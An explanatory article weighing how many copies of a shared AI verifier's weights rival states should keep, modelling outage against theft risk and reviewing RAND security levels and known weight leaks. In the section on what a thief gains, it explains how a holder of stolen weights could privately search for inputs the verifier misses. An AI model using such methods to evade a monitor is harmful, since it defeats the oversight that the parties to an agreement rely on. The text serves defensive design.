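# How many copies of a shared AI verifier's weights to keep: access against the risk of theft

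## What a shared AI verifier is and why its weights need both secrecy and access

A shared AI verifier is an AI model that the parties to an agreement rely on to judge whether each of them is complying. Researchers have proposed such models mainly for agreements between rival states on AI development. States that relied on one would need to be sure that nobody could cut off their access to it, and they would need to keep its weights away from anyone who might misuse them. Extra copies help protect access but make the weights harder to keep secret, so the states have to negotiate how many copies to keep, in what form and who holds them.

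### What the weights are and what it takes to run them

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. The weights then stay fixed, and for practical purposes the file that contains them is the model. To run it, an operator loads the file into the memory of specialised chips, which use the weights to calculate an output from text or some other input. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can do this without permission from the model's makers or a connection to them.

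A state could easily get the hardware to run the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the minimum at roughly as many chips as it takes to fit the model in memory. For some of the best models of 2024, that meant about ten chips, though around 128 would run them more efficiently. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, makes an 800-gigabyte file, which just fits in the memory of ten 80-gigabyte chips. The file also fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive.

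### What two rivals would use a verifier for

Two rival states, A and B, might agree to test every powerful new AI model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails. Neither will let the other inspect its models, which contain military and commercial secrets, and neither will take the other's word for the results. So they build a verifier together and place it with C, a third state that hosts it in a data centre on its own territory. C is a custodian, meaning a state, body or person that holds a copy of the verifier's weights, a share of them or a key to them. When A finishes a new model, it sends the model to C's facility in encrypted form. The verifier tests the model, B receives only the verdict, and the operators erase the machine's working memory. When B finishes a model, the roles reverse.

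The closest published proposal is the "Evaluations Bot" that Scher and Thiergart describe. Testing an AI model well takes more than a fixed list of questions. Testers may have to run repeated experiments, retraining the model slightly between them, with direct access to its weights so that the developer cannot tamper with the results. A state would be very unlikely to give a foreign government's staff that much access, but it might give it to a machine. The two countries would therefore jointly design an AI system to test each side's models, for example in a data centre that both trust. Because both helped design the system, both could be confident that it is competent and has no hidden mechanism for leaking secrets.

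The main advantage of a machine over a human inspector is that its operators can erase its memory. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this erasure can be verified, and that nothing similar is possible with a person. In their most extreme arrangement for human assessors, the assessors live and work for years at sites with no outside connection so that they can't carry secrets out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare AI auditors with fixed test programs. The writers of a fixed program have to foresee how a state might cheat, whereas an AI auditor can devise new tests from what it has just found. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) argues more generally that a capable model can serve as the trusted third party that mutually suspicious parties usually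 lack, provided that it keeps no memory between tasks and its surroundings restrict what information can leave.

Cryptography can do part of this work without an AI judge. An article in Lawfare explains how one state can run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine without revealing the data. This works well once somebody has written the code, but it helps less with a question like "would this model be useful to a weapons maker?", which nobody knows how to reduce to a fixed procedure.

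No shared verifier is in operation. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to do auditing. Agents have become much more capable since then, so reliability against a determined cheat is now the harder condition to meet. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that a model capable enough for a given task might not be trustworthy, and that models would need better resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model break its rules.

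The closest existing efforts to a shared AI verifier are national research projects or political pledges. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes a system from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that distinguishes real nuclear warheads from decoys. It builds on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists jointly proposed more than a decade earlier, but the system itself is Chinese, and its developers had to train it on sensitive nuclear data. In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* objects that such a system cannot create a verification regime that the convention's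 members have not agreed to.

Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported in September that the governments of the United States and China, the most likely A and B, would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by experts from both countries and elsewhere, judge that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, wants scientists from several countries to work out how to run independent checks without exposing model weights. Such checks would protect the weights of the inspected models, but the verifier's own weights also need protection, for partly different reasons.

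### Availability, confidentiality and integrity

Computer security commonly distinguishes three properties of a protected system. The first, availability, means that a party entitled to use the verifier can do so when it needs to. Suppose A suspects B of hiding a dangerous model and demands a check, and B pressures C until C closes the facility to A's staff. This is denial, a deliberate act by one party that stops another from using the verifier, and B can do it without touching the weights. Harack and colleagues treat this kind of risk as unavoidable wherever a facility stands, since a host state can always seize the site by force or limit which people and equipment get in. Denial is worse than an ordinary breakdown because B has most reason to block a check when the check would find something. A may need the verifier just as urgently to clear its own name.

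Confidentiality means that nobody obtains the weights without authorisation. It fails if a technician at C's facility copies the weights onto a drive and gives the drive to B. A and C may not notice for years, because the original stays in place and still works.

Integrity means that the weights, and the system that runs them, remain as the parties approved them. It fails if someone at the facility retrains the verifier slightly, so that it passes any model whose documents contain a certain phrase. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, expresses the requirement as an equation:

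Output = Program(Input)

Here the program is the verifier that A and B approved, the input is the material under inspection, and the output is the verdict. After the retraining, a different program produces the verdict, which looks the same from outside as one from the approved verifier. An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the surrounding software so that it reports "compliant" whatever the model calculates. Checking only the weights file would not detect this change.

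Protecting the secrecy of the weights can put access to them at risk. Harack and colleagues consider a data centre on neutral ground that both sides control jointly. They expect that each side, fearing a physical attack on the facility, might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy its computers without the other's consent. This right protects confidentiality, but if the facility holds the only copy of the verifier, it also lets either side end verification at any time.

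### What a thief gains from a verifier's weights

Anyone who steals an advanced model gets its abilities without paying for the training. With a verifier, the greater harm is probably that B can use a stolen copy to find out in private which violations the verifier misses.

As long as C holds the only copy, B can learn about the verifier's weak points only by submitting material to it. Every submission leaves a log entry, the operators can cap the number, and a long run of nearly identical submissions would look suspicious. If B obtains a copy, it can run the verifier on its own machines, where no log outside its control records what it does. It can test one version of a forbidden project's records, change a detail and try again, as often as its chips allow. It can also examine the verifier's internal calculations to see which changes move the verdict towards "compliant". B then submits the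 version that passed. C's copy has the same weights, so it will usually make the same mistake.

The evidence so far suggests that developers cannot reliably train a verifier to withstand this. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, from 2026, states that no existing defence can stop a determined attacker with access to a model's weights from bypassing the behaviour rules its developers trained into it. This finding concerns AI models in general, and it covers some attacks that would not help B. For example, if B retrains its stolen copy to approve everything, the copy at C is unaffected. B can use only the inputs it discovers against C's copy. Still, the finding means that A cannot count on the model's own training to protect it once B has the weights.

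Scher and Thiergart apply similar reasoning to a simpler device, a classifier that screens the inputs and outputs of a state's AI models for prohibited uses. Country X develops it and country Y has to run it. They advise hiding both the classifier and its judgements from Y to make them harder for Y to get around. They also argue that such a classifier may still be useful if it misses a large share of violations, because an effective violation would probably take many queries and discovering even one would have serious consequences.

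An invented example shows how much that argument depends on secrecy. Suppose the classifier catches only one prohibited query in ten, and a violation takes a hundred queries. If the misses are random, the chance that all hundred get through is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. But a state that holds the weights can test each query beforehand and send only those that pass. If it can find enough passing queries that still serve its purpose, it is almost certain to get all hundred through, even though the classifier's average accuracy has not changed.

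Baker and colleagues note that disclosing the technical details of a verification mechanism lets others stress-test it and can help both sides trust it. They add that disclosure can also help the inspected state spoof the checks, especially if there is too little time to make them airtight, and suggest that it may be best to publish some details and keep others confidential. It is hard to decide which group the weights belong in, because A and B would want to examine them for hidden mechanisms, and the same examination would help either of them find blind spots. For joint design to produce trust without helping either side evade the verifier, A and B would have to build and test it together in a place from which neither can take any files, including the weights.

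### The forms a copy can take

How much a copy adds to access, and how much a thief gains from it, depends on its form.

| Form | What it is | What it takes to get a verdict | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Weights loaded on chips and able to answer queries | A query | The whole model, if the thief can extract it from the live system |
| Archived copy | Weights in storage | Chips, time to load the file and often a key | The whole model, unless the file is encrypted |
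| Ciphertext copy | Encrypted weights | The key, then chips and loading time | Nothing usable without the key |
| Share | One of several pieces of a secret, such as the key | Enough other shares to recover the secret, then the steps for the copy it unlocks | Nothing, unless the thief collects enough shares |

These forms overlap, since a custodian can archive a copy as ciphertext. Shares come from a threshold scheme, which splits a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing. If A, B and C each hold one share of a key in a 2-of-3 scheme, A and C can unlock the verifier over B's objection, but none of them can unlock it alone. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which data that leave a shared facility can be read only with both parties' keys. Applied to the verifier's weights, this would stop B from running a copy in private,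 but it would also let B shut A out by withholding a key. Scher and Thiergart consider dividing the weights themselves between parties, so that neither can run the model without the other.

Keeping a single running copy at C minimises the number of people and machines that can leak the weights, but A loses the verifier if C gives in to B. If A and B each receive a running copy as well, neither can shut the other out, but both can search for the verifier's blind spots. Unlike in ordinary backup, where the people entitled to the data usually have no wish to misuse it, the states with the best claim to access are also the most likely thieves. Every additional site also adds staff, machines and network connections for outsiders to attack. Scher and Thiergart, who want to monitor every use of a model, favour confining its weights to a small number of watched locations, which also makes it easier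 to know where all the copies are. A state that fears being denied access would rather have a copy on its own soil. A ciphertext copy there, with the key split 2-of-3, partly meets both demands. A cannot study the weights alone and B cannot block access alone, but A can use the verifier only if C hands over its key share when asked.

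## How the number of copies changes the chance of an outage and of a theft

Each extra copy adds much less protection against an outage than the one before it, but almost as much risk of theft. The arithmetic is simplest if copies fail or leak independently, which is never quite true of real sites.

### Independent copies

Suppose the parties keep n plain copies, meaning unencrypted ones at separate sites, each able to produce a verdict on its own. At some unpredictable moment in the year, A needs a verdict. Let u be the chance that a given copy is out of action at that moment, and p the chance that somebody steals a given copy during the year. If trouble at one site has no connection with trouble at another, the chance that A finds no working copy is u multiplied by itself n times:

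P(outage) = u^n

For theft it is easier to start from the chance that nothing happens. One copy gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, the chance of a theft is close to np, so three copies carry about three times the risk of one. Nobody has measured u or p for a shared verifier, so the following table uses illustrative values of u = 5% and p = 1%.

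| Copies | No copy works when needed | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.99% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.97% | 26.0% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 3.94% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 4.90% | 39.5% |

The second copy cuts the chance of an outage from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400, or by 4.75 percentage points, and adds about one point to the yearly chance of a theft. The third copy adds another point of theft risk but cuts the outage risk by only about a quarter of a point. The fifth copy cuts the outage risk by less than a thousandth of a point.

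### When a further copy pays

To weigh the two risks against each other, the parties have to put costs on them. Let D be the cost of needing a verdict and finding no copy working, and S the cost of a theft. Assume that a second theft costs nothing extra, since the first already gave everything away. The expected cost for the year is then

D × u^n + S × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The nth copy lowers the first term by D × u^(n−1) × (1 − u) and raises the second by S × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). It pays if the saving is larger than the added cost, which means

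S/D < [(1 − u)/p] × [u/(1 − p)]^(n−1)

With the illustrative figures, the limit on S/D is 95 for the first copy, about 4.8 for the second, 0.24 for the third and 0.012 for the fourth. If a theft would be more than 95 times as bad as an outage, the parties do better with no verifier. If it would be between 4.8 and 95 times as bad, they should keep one copy, and if between 0.24 and 4.8 times, two. A third copy is worth keeping only if a theft would be less than about a quarter as bad as an outage.

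A ratio that low is hard to justify for plain copies. An outage cancels or delays one check, while a thief who studies the weights may be able to spoil every later check. The main exception is a crisis in which a state that can't get a verdict would assume the worst and leave the agreement or attack, which could make D enormous.

The limits also depend heavily on u and p. The limit for the second copy is roughly u/p. If a site is as likely to lose its copy to a thief during the year as to be down when someone needs it, a second copy is worth keeping only if a theft would do less harm than an outage. If u is 20% instead of 5%, the limits rise to about 16 for the second copy and 3.3 for the third. Parties who expect poor access can therefore reasonably argue for three copies, while those who trust their host have little reason to want more than one. Much of the disagreement between A and B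 over the number of copies would probably result from differences in how far they trust C.

### Outages end and thefts do not

Most technical outages are short. In a year of data from tens of Google's storage clusters, fewer than a tenth of the periods in which a machine was unavailable lasted longer than 15 minutes (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*). An hour's delay would do little harm to most compliance checks, so u should include only outages long enough to matter. A thief, by contrast, keeps the file, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

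The yearly figures therefore understate how much extra copies add to the risk of theft. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^(10n), or about 9.6% with one copy, 26% with three and 39.5% with five, as shown in the last column of the table.

Both risks can be expressed as expected time over the decade if u is the share of time a copy is down and the weights count as exposed from the start of the year in which somebody first steals them. With one copy, the parties should expect about half a year of outage and about half a year of exposure. With two, they should expect nine days of outage and just over a year of exposure, and with three, 11 hours of outage and a year and a half of exposure.

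If both kinds of harm grow with each year they last, a second copy is worth keeping only when a year of exposure is less than about 0.95 times as harmful as a year of outage. For a third copy, the limit is about 0.05. The parties could shorten the exposure by replacing the verifier with a newly trained one. Replacing it on a fixed schedule would help even against thefts that nobody noticed, as long as the tricks a thief worked out on the old model fail on the new one.

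### Events that disable every copy

The formula u^n breaks down once a single event can take out several copies together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that with probability c such an event has disabled every copy at the moment of need, and that otherwise each copy fails for reasons of its own with probability v. Then

P(outage) = c + (1 − c) × v^n

Adding copies reduces only the second term, so the chance of an outage never falls below c. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) concludes that where common causes are significant, using more than two or three identical units usually adds little reliability.

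The β-factor model is a standard way to estimate c. It assigns a fraction β of each unit's failures to common causes and the rest to independent ones. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, traces the model to the nuclear industry in 1974. Jones gives one tenth as the typical value of β, so c is a tenth of the verifier's 5%, or 0.5%. The chance of an outage is then 0.70% with two copies, 0.51% with three and 0.50% with four or five. With three copies, this is about 40 times the chance if all failures were independent.

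The limits on S/D change only slightly, to about 4.3 for the second copy and 0.20 for the third. Common causes therefore have little effect on how many copies the parties should keep, but they greatly reduce the protection those copies give. With three copies, about 98% of the remaining outage risk comes from the shared event, so the parties would gain far more by making that event less likely than by adding a fourth copy.

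The fixed floor is a simplification, because the β-factor model assumes that every shared event disables every unit. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that for highly redundant systems the model predicts lower reliability than engineers observe. Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy*, used nuclear-industry data in which a shared event is less likely to disable a whole group when the group is large. He applied the data to communication lines on a space vehicle, each with an assumed 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If two lines failed independently, the chance of losing both would be 1 in a million. With common causes included, he put the chance of losing every line at 1 in 14,300 for two lines, 1 in 24,300 for three and 1 in 233,200 for eight. Adding the second line cut the risk by a factor of 14, and adding six more cut it by a further factor of 16.

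Data storage offers closer parallels to a verifier. Baker, Shah and colleagues list some things that separate copies can turn out to share in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, such as an administrator who can delete all of them, an outside licence server or a single encryption key. They also describe a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup across a river took over as planned, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and eventually it could not keep running unattended.

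Their model uses a correlation factor, α, instead of a floor. After the first failure, the expected wait for the next is multiplied by α. For two copies on disks that operators check three times a year, they calculate a 0.8% chance of losing the data within 50 years if faults are independent, and a 7.8% chance if α is 0.1. Correlation multiplies the average time until all r copies are gone by α^(r−1), so with α at 0.1 that time is ten times shorter for two copies and a hundred times shorter for three. Their estimates of α span at least five orders of magnitude, so a party that knew its equipment well could still be badly wrong about the combined reliability of its copies.

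At Google, Ford and colleagues found that 37% of machine failures came in bursts, in which at least two machines failed within two minutes of each other. Power cuts and staged software upgrades caused some of these bursts. The share should be lower for copies in different countries, because many of Google's machines stood in the same racks. But every copy of the verifier would run the same approved weights and the same version of the software around them, so a faulty update could stop every site at once. B could also put pressure on several hosts at the same time. Extra copies don't protect against a mistake in the model itself, because every copy would make it.

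### Thieves choose where to attack

Theft risks are not independent either, and their correlation lowers the chance of at least one theft. Suppose that half of the 1% risk at each site comes from a flaw that all the sites share, such as a bug in the software that serves the model, and half from local weaknesses. A thief who can exploit the shared flaw needs only one copy, so extra copies don't add to that half of the risk. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then 1.99% with three copies, compared with 2.97% if the risks were independent, and 2.98% with five copies, compared with 4.90%. If every theft came through the shared flaw, the chance would be the same with five copies as with one.

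The parties therefore face a trade-off between preventing outages and preventing theft. To guard against common-cause failures, Jones recommends components of different designs from different manufacturers, in separate places and under separate control, which lowers c. But if five sites have five different security systems, a thief has five different chances of finding a weak one, and the total risk of theft rises back towards np.

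The larger problem is that p is an average, and thieves do not pick sites at random. Suppose an attacker can make one serious attempt, which would succeed with probability 2% at each of four sites and 30% at a fifth. His chance of success is 7.6%, the average, if he picks a site at random, but 30% if he has studied the sites and picks the weakest. Closing the weakest site would cut the informed attacker's chance to 2%, while closing any other site would not change it. Adding a sixth copy at a site as strong as the first four would not change it either. The approximation np can therefore overstate the risk added by a well-guarded copy and greatly understate the risk added by a badly guarded one.

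The number of copies may also affect how hard thieves try. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models an attacker and a defender who each weigh the cost of effort against what they stand to gain. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter further attempts. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must make the greatest effort possible and the attacker keeps trying. Varian's defender protects a single system. Each extra copy of a verifier's weights adds a site to guard to the same standard, while the thief's potential gain stays the same. Enough copies could therefore make a verifier worth attacking when a single copy was not. If the security budget is fixed, each new site also leaves less money to protect the existing ones.

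### Best shot and weakest link

Economists have names for the two patterns behind these results. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer considered two other rules:

Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

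Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here X is the amount that everyone gets and each x is one member's contribution. His example of the weakest link, as Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the height of that stretch determines how well everyone is protected. For the best shot, Varian suggests a city with several walls, where only the highest wall matters.

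Availability is close to a best-shot good, since one working copy is enough for everybody, and confidentiality is close to a weakest-link good, since one leak is enough to lose the secret. The fit is not exact, because a poor copy sometimes works while the best one is down, and a thief sometimes fails at the weakest site and succeeds at a stronger one, so the probability formulas include every copy. The verifier's weights fit the theory better than its own example, Anarchia, does. Brooks objects that Anarchia is a bad example because a careful resident could build a wall around all of his own land and stay dry whatever the neighbours did. With the weights, A can guard its own copy perfectly and still suffer if B obtains the same file from C.

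The two rules also give custodians different incentives. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short of what the community needs by less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together, and by more under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed this pattern, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. In Varian's version of the best-shot case, only the member with the most to gain relative to cost makes any effort. Three custodians who each count on the other two to keep a copy running could therefore end up with one well-kept copy and two that nobody has tested for months. The u for those two would be much higher than the parties had assumed.

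The theory seems more encouraging for secrecy, because a custodian who cuts corners also lowers its own protection. But Varian finds that the member with the least to gain relative to cost sets the level of effort for everyone. If custodians differ, adding more makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the lowest level of effort can only stay the same or fall. He also assumes that every member wants the system to stay secure, which is doubtful when the custodians include the most likely thieves.

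Varian proposes a standard of care for the weakest-link case. If a careless member has to compensate the others after any failure, the others have less reason to be careful. He shows that a negligence rule, under which a member pays only if its effort fell below an agreed level, can bring everyone's effort up to the right level. For the verifier, this would favour minimum security requirements and inspections at every site over a promise to pay for leaks. Compensation would also be a poor remedy because a leak may never be discovered.

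*Data survivability vs. security in information systems* (Levitin, Hausken and colleagues, 2012) models a defender who separately chooses how many blocks to divide the data into and how many copies of each block to keep. More blocks make theft harder because a thief must collect all of them, and more copies make the data harder to destroy, though both use up storage. If the parties keep whole copies of the weights, there is only one block, so they can choose only the number of copies.

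### Sagan's case against redundancy

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways adding backups can do harm. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his main passages.

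First, an extra component can cause a failure that destroys the others. Sagan's example is a jet engine, which can keep an aircraft flying if the other engines stop but can also catch fire and bring it down. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, also an illustrative figure, the chance of losing the aircraft is 1% with one engine, 0.80% with two and 1.2% with three. Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more. Similarly, an extra guard could be an insider who works for the attackers.

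Unlike the floor c, this risk grows with the number of copies. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) separates cascading failures, which start in one unit and spread, from failures with a common external cause. Adding engines or copies doesn't change the chance of an earthquake, but each added unit is one more place where a cascade can start.

A stolen copy could start such a cascade. If the parties learned that someone had stolen the weights from one site, they might stop trusting the verifier everywhere and withdraw it. The figures here assume that they always discover a theft and always withdraw the verifier, and they count the whole year as lost. With u at 5% and p at 1%, the chance of having no usable verifier when one is needed is 5.95% with one copy, 2.2% with two and 3.0% with three. Two copies then give the best access, and a third makes access worse, even without counting the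 harm the thief can do.

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to cover for them, much the same weakness as in the best-shot case. It affects guards and agencies, unlike engine parts, because they know they have backups. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had two rubber seals in each critical joint of its booster rockets. On the night before the launch in January 1986, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold weakened both seals. An operator of the verifier could similarly install an untested update because other sites hold copies, but those copies would not protect against a faulty update if the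 other sites then installed it too.

The replies mostly dispute how strong these effects are. Yellman thinks that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that the mechanisms exist but notes that no public data show their size, and that the modelled relationship between the number of guards and protection depends on arbitrary choices. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, protection peaks at 84% with two guards in Sagan's model, but at 92% with five in Bunn's, after which it declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, protection rises to nearly 100% and stays there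 for any plausible number of guards. Bunn recommends settling the matter with data from mock attacks, which American nuclear facilities already had to undergo.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security service that hires more guards whenever security seems to fall short. Infiltration alone was enough to make the policy backfire. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from infiltration, while overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire. The simulation cannot show that real guards behave this way, since Ghaffarzadegan built it from Sagan's hypotheses. In the simulation, the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while their number grew, which matters for infiltration. Parties who added copies without adding inspectors would be in a similar position.

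Bunn's best argument for larger guard forces is that guards can watch each other. A large force can require two people to be present at all times wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe, and a single traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five. This supports putting more guards at each of the verifier's sites, but not adding sites. A second copy in another country may help the parties notice that somebody has altered the first, but it does not stop a thief from reading the first, and it needs its own guards.

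## How copies of model weights are stolen, in storage and in use

A copy's risk of theft depends on how its custodian stores, moves and runs the weights. A thief can copy the file from a disk, intercept it on the way to a new site or extract it from a machine that is answering queries. Encryption protects weights well in storage and in transit if the keys stay safe. Weights in use are harder to protect because the chips need them in readable form, and they are hardest to protect from a thief who controls the building.

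### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Much of the later work on protecting weights uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. These include guessing a password, bribing an employee, breaking in with weapons and seizing the site with troops. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Many are separate routes to the same file, so improving software security does not prevent theft through a bribed guard.

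RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main rules for the weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt where possible and log access | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keep weights on servers only, always encrypted, and control stray copies | Not specified |
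| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use a few central locations, and have several people approve each new copy | 2 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate the machines physically, limit their output in hardware and use confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the weights completely or seal them in special hardware | 8 |

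States are the most likely thieves of a shared verifier, so only SL4 and SL5 come close to what A and B would need. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that, as of May 2025, most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, and a few were perhaps starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate by Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group trying to make SL5 possible.

Even SL5 may not cover the verifier's case, because most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that weights are much harder for an organisation to protect if its own country's intelligence services routinely use state power at home. The government of C, or of B if B hosts a copy, could send police to seize the weights.

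### What the highest level costs in access

At SL5, secrecy takes priority over access. If somebody loses a key, the data are lost permanently, because RAND rules out recovering the key or getting in another way. Staff may not break a security rule even when the system is down, for example by connecting outside equipment to an isolated network to find a fault.

These rules close a route of attack that particularly worries RAND. In many organisations a few people, such as system administrators or legal staff, can bypass the normal controls in an emergency, and an attacker who compromises one of them gets past most of the defences at once. The parties to a verification agreement would be under strong pressure to create such a bypass, since A will want access if C stops cooperating.

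Without one, only another copy with its own key can protect A against a lost key or a broken site. RAND's report does not address this problem because it covers only confidentiality and leaves availability and integrity to others. States that lose their only verifier during a dispute may not be able to agree on a new one, whereas a company that loses a model can train another.

### Stored copies and the people who can reach them

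RAND advises organisations to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and considers this a precondition for many other protections. If a less secure copy exists anywhere, a thief can steal that one instead of a well-guarded one. Such copies often arise by accident. A researcher makes a temporary copy and forgets it, training leaves intermediate versions behind, or a team keeps a backup that the security staff don't know about. In one of RAND's examples from outside AI, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street in 2017. It held confidential details of the airport's security, including plans for protecting the Queen. According to Thiergart, AI companies still sometimes had weights on researchers' laptops in 2025.

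RAND allows multiple copies but objects to any that nobody tracks or guards properly. Its SL3 rules allow separate copies for training, research and public use, and SL4 allows a copy at each of several protected sites. Three declared copies of the verifier at three equally secure sites would fit this advice, but keeping one official copy at C would not if the laboratory that built the verifier still had a late training version on a server. That version might share most of the finished model's blind spots, so A and B would have to secure or destroy everything left over from development before they counted their copies.

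The experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to copy them. RAND thinks better interfaces can ease the dispute, since people who can use a model without reading its weights have much less to steal.

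More copies would intensify this dispute. A company that opens another data centre can leave the same 20 people in charge of copying, but rival custodians would each want their own staff, so three custodians might have 60 such people. Suppose that B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of recruiting each person, and that a recruit can steal the weights alone. The yearly chance of a theft is then about 2% with 20 people and 5.8% with 60. RAND's rule that several people must approve each copy would greatly lower both figures, but only if the approvers do not all answer to the same government.

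### Three leaks from widely shared models

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one leading AI model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked and could not be taken back. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a copy was circulating on a public file-sharing network. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process. The leak shows that an application form and a licence don't keep weights secret once many people hold readable files. It is weaker evidence against keeping three guarded copies of a verifier, because Meta meant the model for researchers at many institutions and did not control the machines they kept it on.

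The Mistral leak, in January 2024, involved fewer recipients. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an older model. He also said that Mistral had distributed the model quite openly, so this was not a failure of strict security either.

In the third case, hackers broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for others and has more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's notice of 9 November. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. In the second, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and on 24 October they reached those machines through the provider and ran their own program.

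A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*, adds that the intruders had access to incomplete model weights belonging to some customers, although Fireworks had at first found no unauthorised access to models. A mainland Chinese report, 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, calls the weights unfinished, which could mean models still in training rather than fragments of files. It also reports that the attackers wanted access credentials to resell, and that Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, so even a partial breach reduced legitimate users' access to the service.

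Of the three cases, the Fireworks case is the closest to that of a shared verifier, because customers had deliberately placed their models with a custodian. The second intrusion came through one of that custodian's suppliers, so counting the official copies would have missed one place thieves could attack from. These reports don't show that anyone took a complete working model, or that fewer copies would have prevented the breach.

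All three cases became public because somebody published the weights or a company reported a crime. A state that stole a verifier from a single closely held site would not publish the weights or report the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most attacks they knew of by the best-equipped states had never become public. The known leaks therefore can't show how much safer a closely held copy is.

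### Copies in transit

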